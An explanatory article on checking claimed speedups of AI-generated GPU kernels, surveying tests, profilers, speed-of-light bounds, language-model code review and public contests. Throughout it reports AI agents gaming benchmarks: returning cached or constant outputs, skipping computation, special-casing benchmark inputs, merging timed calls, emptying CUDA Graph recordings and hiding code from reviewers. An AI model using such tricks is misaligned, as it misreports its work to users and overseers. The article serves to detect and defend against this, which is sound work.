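Rerunning the original test code can repeat the original error. Wafer's 104x kernel passed again when the company retested it by hand with its existing checks. The kernel requested 65,792 bytes of on-chip memory per group of threads, 256 more than its AMD GPU had, so it read some of its data from uninitialized memory. AMD's software launched it anyway. The retest missed this fault, but a newer version of the software exposed it when it blocked the launch.

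Wafer then added a test that runs a kernel several times on the same input and requires bit-identical outputs. This can catch kernels that return uninitialized memory, because its contents usually change between runs. The test still accepts a kernel that returns the same wrong answer every time. It can also reject a correct kernel that adds numbers in a varying order, because the order affects rounding.

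People who rerun kernels make mistakes too. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, retested every claimed speedup in a separate process. At first they forgot to reset the random seed before creating each network, so the original and generated versions had different weights, and three correct convolution kernels appeared to be wrong by 140%. Their own timing loop also paused between runs, which let the GPU lower its clock speed and led them to withdraw a genuine result. They found ten such errors in their work, four of them by running a known-good, hand-written kernel through the whole test.

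After these repairs, 22 of GPT-5.6's kernels for 56 single-operation tasks beat the fastest of their PyTorch baselines, which included torch.compile. Those 22 kernels had a median speedup of 1.235x and a maximum of 3.057x.

### Filling the output with junk

A tester can check more directly than by swapping the run order by filling the output memory with NaN ("not a number"), which never equals anything. Generated programs usually reserve their own output memory, so the tester fills a block of the right size with NaN and releases it just before the run. PyTorch will probably give that block to the kernel. Any NaN in the result then marks a number the kernel failed to write. The tester needs a program that runs, but not its source code.

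Agarwal and colleagues measured the share of the output that each kernel wrote. One of their tasks applies softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers. The correct values average about 0.0000025, so small that zeros pass KernelBench's test. A kernel with a measured speedup of 283x wrote only 0.3% of its output. Each row added up to 0.0026 instead of 1, as it would if the kernel had processed only 1,024 numbers per row.

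Some correct kernels also leave part of the output unwritten. GPT-5.6's kernel for upper triangular matrices wrote 50.01% of its output, which was right because the rest should be zero. The tester therefore has to compare the share written with the share of nonzero numbers in the correct answer.

A kernel that fills its output with wrong numbers passes this check. Another kernel for the same softmax task treated each block of 1,024 numbers as a whole row. Its outputs were 384 times too large but still below the tolerance, and its speedup was a believable 1.741x. The team considered it their best result for two days. Each row of its output added up to exactly 384, so the kernel must have filled all 384 blocks. The team's claim that the share of output written would also have exposed it therefore seems wrong.

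Two other tests do catch it. One divides the error by the size of the correct output instead of using a fixed tolerance, and the other checks that each row adds up to 1. The row-sum check is not enough on its own, because a kernel that wrote 1/393,216 everywhere would pass without reading its input.

### New values and new sizes

A tester with the kernel and the reference program can also try inputs the kernel's developer did not use. Zhang and colleagues multiplied KernelBench's standard inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. The negative inputs caught the most failures, including GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel with a fake 374x speedup. On Level 1, these tests lowered GPT-5.5's geometric mean speedup from 1.37x to 1.17x. Across all levels, the tests combined with a TF32 baseline lowered it from 1.43x to 0.88x.

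Testing on new sizes alone would have missed the fake ReLU, because it runs a correct kernel whenever the input does not have the benchmark's shape. But such tests catch other faults. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three language models optimize kernels for 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks on Apple's Metal platform. Of 53 kernels that won on the original settings, 16 lost their advantage on settings that the search had not used. Some of the 16 checked for the benchmark's exact settings and ran slow or incorrect code on any others. Gallego counts only part of the 16 as gaming and classes the rest as overfitting or harmless.

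Speed also needs testing on the new inputs. Zhang and colleagues used theirs only to check correctness, so a kernel with a fast path for the benchmark's usual inputs and a slow, correct path for everything else would keep its full speedup. Gallego recommends timing the unseen settings too. These settings must also be hard to list in advance, since a kernel can contain a special case for each of a few known settings. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that developers could anticipate their fixed changes, and that a model with repeated feedback could learn to pass them.

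The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab added a function to KernelBench that draws inputs from several distributions, including strictly positive ones and ones with many extreme values. Users have to switch it on, because the default is still the normal distribution.

### Timing with an independent tool

Nvidia's profiler, Nsight Compute, records each kernel that runs on the GPU and how long it takes. It also records work on a second stream, because it doesn't rely on the harness's start and stop marks. An outsider needs the program and a suitable GPU to use it.

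The profiler helped explain a false result in a contest run by GPU MODE, an online community of GPU programmers. The task was a set of matrix multiplications in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format. According to GPU MODE's *Blackwell NVFP4 Kernel Hackathon*, this round ran from January 17 to February 13, 2026. The harness timed 15 calls together and divided the total by 15. A submission written by an AI agent combined the work of all 15 calls into one kernel launch. GPU MODE (2026) published these times, in microseconds:

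| Test case | One normal call | All 15 in one launch | Reported time per call | False speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.23 | 345.98 | 23.07 | 1.70x |
| 3 | 21.34 | 126.98 | 8.47 | 2.52x |
| 4 | 18.75 | 72.51 | 4.83 | 3.88x |

Profiling showed that the kernel took about 19.5 microseconds even with almost nothing to compute. The combined launch incurred this startup time once instead of 15 times. On the first test case, which has more work per call, the submission did not combine calls. When GPU MODE forced it to, 15 times the work took 13.9 times as long. The GPU did perform all the calculations, but a user who needs one result before requesting the next would not get the 4.83-microsecond time. Checking each result before making the next call would have prevented the submission from combining them.

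*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Nvidia, describes a program that exploited CUDA Graphs. The program computed the correct output during recording but left the recording empty, so each timed replay took almost no time and left that output in place. A profiler would show that no kernel ran during the replays.

A profiler doesn't check whether a kernel did the right computation. Sakana's faulty kernel really was fast, because it skipped most of the multiplication. Nsight Compute also leaves out the gaps between launches, which makes programs that launch many small kernels look faster than they are. Kernels must still be compared under equal conditions, so Lin and colleagues fix the GPU's clock speed and clear its cache before every run.

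### The speed-of-light bound

An outsider can check one thing without any code, which is whether the hardware could have finished in the claimed time. The speed-of-light bound is the larger of two times:

bound = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

It takes the larger one because a GPU can calculate and move data simultaneously. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab works it out for multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in BF16 on an H100. The multiplication needs about 137 billion operations, as many as the baseline in the diagonal matrix task. The H100's Tensor Cores have a peak of about 990 trillion BF16 operations per second:

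137 billion / 990 trillion per second ≈ 0.138 milliseconds

The kernel also has to read two matrices and write one, at two bytes per number. The lab puts this traffic at 96 MB:

96 MB / 3.35 TB per second ≈ 0.029 milliseconds

The 96 MB of traffic is in binary megabytes, which equals 101 MB in decimal units and takes 0.030 milliseconds to move. The arithmetic takes longer, at least 0.138 milliseconds, so any claimed time below that is impossible.

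A false kernel can easily stay above that. Suppose a good library kernel takes 0.20 milliseconds, and a faulty kernel is just as efficient but skips a quarter of the multiplications. It takes 0.15 milliseconds and shows a speedup of 1.33x, and the bound raises no objection. With this baseline, the check catches only speedups above

0.20 / 0.138 ≈ 1.45x

If the baseline takes 2 milliseconds, the bound misses false speedups of up to about 14x. It is therefore least effective for slow baselines, which also produce the largest speedups.

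A correct kernel can also beat a badly chosen bound. It may use a number format with fewer bits than the one used to calculate the bound, or an algebraic shortcut that avoids most of the operations. Lin and colleagues calculate their bounds from the sizes of the matrices, not their values, so the bounds don't account for some of these shortcuts. When a kernel's time falls below the bound, the researchers inspect both the kernel and the bound.

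The bound also shows how far a kernel with a real speedup is from the hardware's limit. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between speedup over PyTorch and closeness to that limit. Some kernels were 10 times faster than PyTorch but still more than 10 times slower than the bound.

### Reading the code

Reading the source code can reveal that a kernel returns a constant, skips steps or reuses stored results, even when it passes every numerical test. But a search can produce thousands of kernels, so researchers increasingly use language models to read the code.

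The most detailed test of this approach is the March 2026 Nvidia study *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*. Its agents had 40 attempts at each of 59 KernelBench tasks. Hari and colleagues then applied three detectors to the results:

- The first flagged kernels that ran more than 10% faster than the speed-of-light bound. It assumed FP16 arithmetic, so that kernels could use 16-bit formats without being flagged.
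- In the second, a language model compared each kernel with the original program and a description of the work it should do. It labeled the kernel as having no issues, minor issues or gaming.
- The third searched the profiler's log for programs that ran only PyTorch's own library kernels.

For one agent based on GPT-5.2, applying the detectors lowered the geometric mean speedup from 5.34x to 2.85x. The bound alone caught few gaming kernels, because most were not fast enough to exceed it. The language model caught the rest, including kernels that returned a constant or stored answer, which it flagged 104 to 139 times per GPT-5.2 agent. Other kernels skipped a step, computed only part of the output, or replaced a complicated function with a straight line fitted to the benchmark's inputs. Agents that found a shortcut tended to keep it in later attempts.

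Part of the cut from 5.34x to 2.85x came from removing programs that only call PyTorch functions. These programs can give correct answers and real speedups, but Hari and colleagues removed them because the study was about writing new kernels. They attribute most of the drop for GPT-5.2 to gaming. For the matching agent based on the weaker GPT-5-mini, removing the PyTorch-only programs lowered the speedup from 2.28x to 1.27x.

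The team also tried simply telling the agents not to game the test or rely on PyTorch. It repeated the GPT-5-mini runs with these instructions and counted the flagged attempts:

| GPT-5-mini agent | PyTorch-only, before and after | Gaming, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 113 → 8 | 9 → 1 |
| With a compact kernel language | 345 → 51 | 50 → 95 |
| With speed-of-light guidance | 15 → 10 | 3 → 11 |
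| With both | 63 → 26 | 35 → 19 |

The instructions made PyTorch-only programs less common in every row, but gaming rose in two rows and fell in two. With one repeat per agent, some of the changes may be chance, but the instructions were not a reliable defense. Other developers still use such instructions. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), early runs reported speedups above 1,000x because the kernel returned stored outputs after the first iteration. The developers then added rules against such tricks to every agent's first prompt.

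Language models also make mistakes as reviewers. Zhang and colleagues had two models read 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch after all the other tests. Both models flagged the same six as suspicious, but a manual review cleared two of those as ordinary optimizations for a fixed size. In *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish*, Johnson reports a similar false alarm from METR's Kernel Reward Hacking Challenge, where Anthropic's Claude checks submissions for cheating.

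Lin and colleagues found that some submissions stored compiled machine code as a text string and loaded it at runtime, which left a reviewer little to read. Overall, they flagged 14.5% of their agent's submissions for reward hacking. They use a language model to screen all code, and a person reviews any solution they might adopt as a new baseline.

### The audit of Sakana's archive

Hari and colleagues applied a similar review to Sakana's published kernels. For each of their 59 tasks, a language model read the kernels that Sakana had labeled correct, starting with the fastest, and stopped at the first one it accepted. It rejected kernels for gaming or for using only PyTorch functions.

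The model accepted kernels for 52 tasks, 28 with no issues and 24 with minor ones. It rejected every candidate for five tasks, and another two had no correct kernel in the archive. The accepted kernels had a geometric mean speedup of 1.13x.

The model read 450 kernels to find those 52 and rejected almost 400. The five tasks without an acceptable kernel could account for most of the rejections, since there are about 70 kernels labeled correct per task. The rejection rate therefore doesn't show that nearly 90% of the archive is faulty.

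The audit did not run any of the kernels. The 1.13x figure comes from Sakana's own timings and carries over any errors in them. The evidence that the kernels are correct is Sakana's test and a language model's reading of the code. *EvoEngineer* timed the kernels again, so it is better evidence of their speed. The audit is more informative about what the code does, and it supports a modest typical gain over PyTorch.

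### Using the kernel in a real model

Another check is to put the kernel into a working model and measure whether the whole model gets faster and still gives good answers. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) does this with software that companies use to run language models. It measures how long the model takes to produce its first token and each later one, then tests its accuracy. A kernel that hides work on another stream still delays the response, and one that reuses old stored results soon makes the model's answers worse. The timing and accuracy tests run in separate processes, where the kernel can't tamper with them.

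This check requires the most from an outsider, who needs code that fits into the serving software and a GPU large enough for the model. It can also miss errors too small to affect the model's accuracy score.

A faster kernel may also barely speed up the whole model. Agarwal and colleagues profiled seven workloads and found that the operations that AI-generated kernels might improve took 8.9% to 58.2% of the running time. In the Transformers they ran, matrix multiplication and attention kernels that experts had already optimized took 80% to 86% of the time.

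The team projects savings of 1.3% to 2.5% for Transformers, but these figures seem too high. They match what the team's formula gives for the success rate and median speedup it measured on kernels for recommender systems, which choose products or ads to show. With the team's own KernelBench results, 22 successes in 56 tasks and a median speedup of 1.235x, the same formula gives only 0.7% to 1.3%. If timings vary by 2% from run to run, a test on the whole model can't distinguish such a gain from no gain. Recommender systems are easier to test this way because their projected saving is 8.6%.

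### Public competitions

The organizers of a public competition run every entrant's kernels on the same hardware with the same test. GPU MODE began a series of these competitions in 2025. Its *News and Announcements* describes the first, a $100,000 contest with AMD that gave participants free access to MI300 GPUs. The group's platform, *KernelBot*, publishes every submission under an open license when a contest ends, so others can read and rerun the code.

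Competitions also provide a stronger baseline than PyTorch, because each entry can be compared with the others. In June 2026, GPU MODE held a contest in QR decomposition, which splits a matrix into two factors. The test multiplied the factors and compared the product with the original matrix. In *Auto-research with codex*, sankalp describes directing OpenAI's coding agent Codex to write an entry, over more than 1,500 submissions in 14 days. The entry cut the average time from about 419 milliseconds to 1.8, a speedup of 232x, but it came 12th out of 183. The speedup was so large because PyTorch's function was slow on this task.

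SyFI (2026), a research team at the University of Washington, reports that its fully autonomous agent won one category of a kernel contest at the MLSys conference. An entry in which people helped the agent came second.

A competition's test can still miss a false speedup. In July 2026, an entry in GPU MODE's contest on eigendecomposition, another matrix problem, led the ranking with an average of 1.2 milliseconds, compared with 7.1 for the runner-up. The entrant's AI agent, Twinkle, explained the result in *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*. The harness ran each program without a timer to check its answers, then timed it on the same matrices. The entry solved each matrix during the untimed run and stored the solution. In the timed run, it recognized the matrix from 256 sampled numbers and returned the stored solution.

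All the answers were correct, so filling the output with junk would not have exposed the false speedup. The harness cleared the GPU's cache between runs, but this did not affect the program's own stored results. The reported time would also have passed a check against the memory bound, the minimum time needed to move the data. For a workload of 640 512-by-512 matrices, reading the inputs and writing the results moves about 1.3 GB, which takes only 0.17 milliseconds at the 8 TB per second of the contest's B200 GPU.

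Twinkle recommends using a new matrix for every timed call, so that stored answers are useless. The entry soon disappeared from the ranking. The best version without stored answers took 29.9 milliseconds, which would have put it outside the top 20.

GPU MODE's organizers have since automated much of their cheat detection. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat* (Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues) describes KernelGuard, which combines fixed rules, a cautious speed-of-light check and a language model that looks for exploits. When the model flags a new trick with high confidence, KernelGuard adds a rule against it. In three AMD contests, hacked submissions fell from 3.45% of 141,800 submissions to 0.37% of the next 40,998. Those figures include only hacks the organizers recognized, so unnoticed tricks could account for part of the fall.

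### Claims with and without released code

How much outsiders learned about the 2025 announcements depended heavily on what the developers released.

| Announcement | What outsiders could run | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer | The kernels | A kernel that passed because of reused memory, within a day |
| Stanford's fast kernels | The kernels | A numerically unstable LayerNorm |
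| CUDA-L1 | The programs | Timing errors and weak baselines |
| Gimlet Labs' Apple kernels | A few examples | Almost no gain from a claimed 18x speedup, on an older computer |
| Nvidia's attention kernels | Neither the kernels nor the verifier | Nothing |
| Google's AlphaEvolve kernels | Nothing that Google timed | Nothing |

People have found more errors in the claims with released code, but only because they could test those claims. No one has found an error in Nvidia's or Google's kernels, but outsiders haven't been able to check them.

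Publishing every kernel is more useful than publishing a few successful ones. Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) complain in *AgentKernelArena*, a benchmark from AMD, that most public evidence about AI coding agents is still "a cherry-picked demo on a single kernel". Cursor released the final solutions behind its 2026 results, 19% of which were more than twice as fast as their baselines. Agarwal and colleagues went further and released all 879 of their evaluations, along with the code that checks them. Sakana's archive also contains much more than the fastest kernel for each task, so when a reviewer rejected that kernel, there was usually another one to check.
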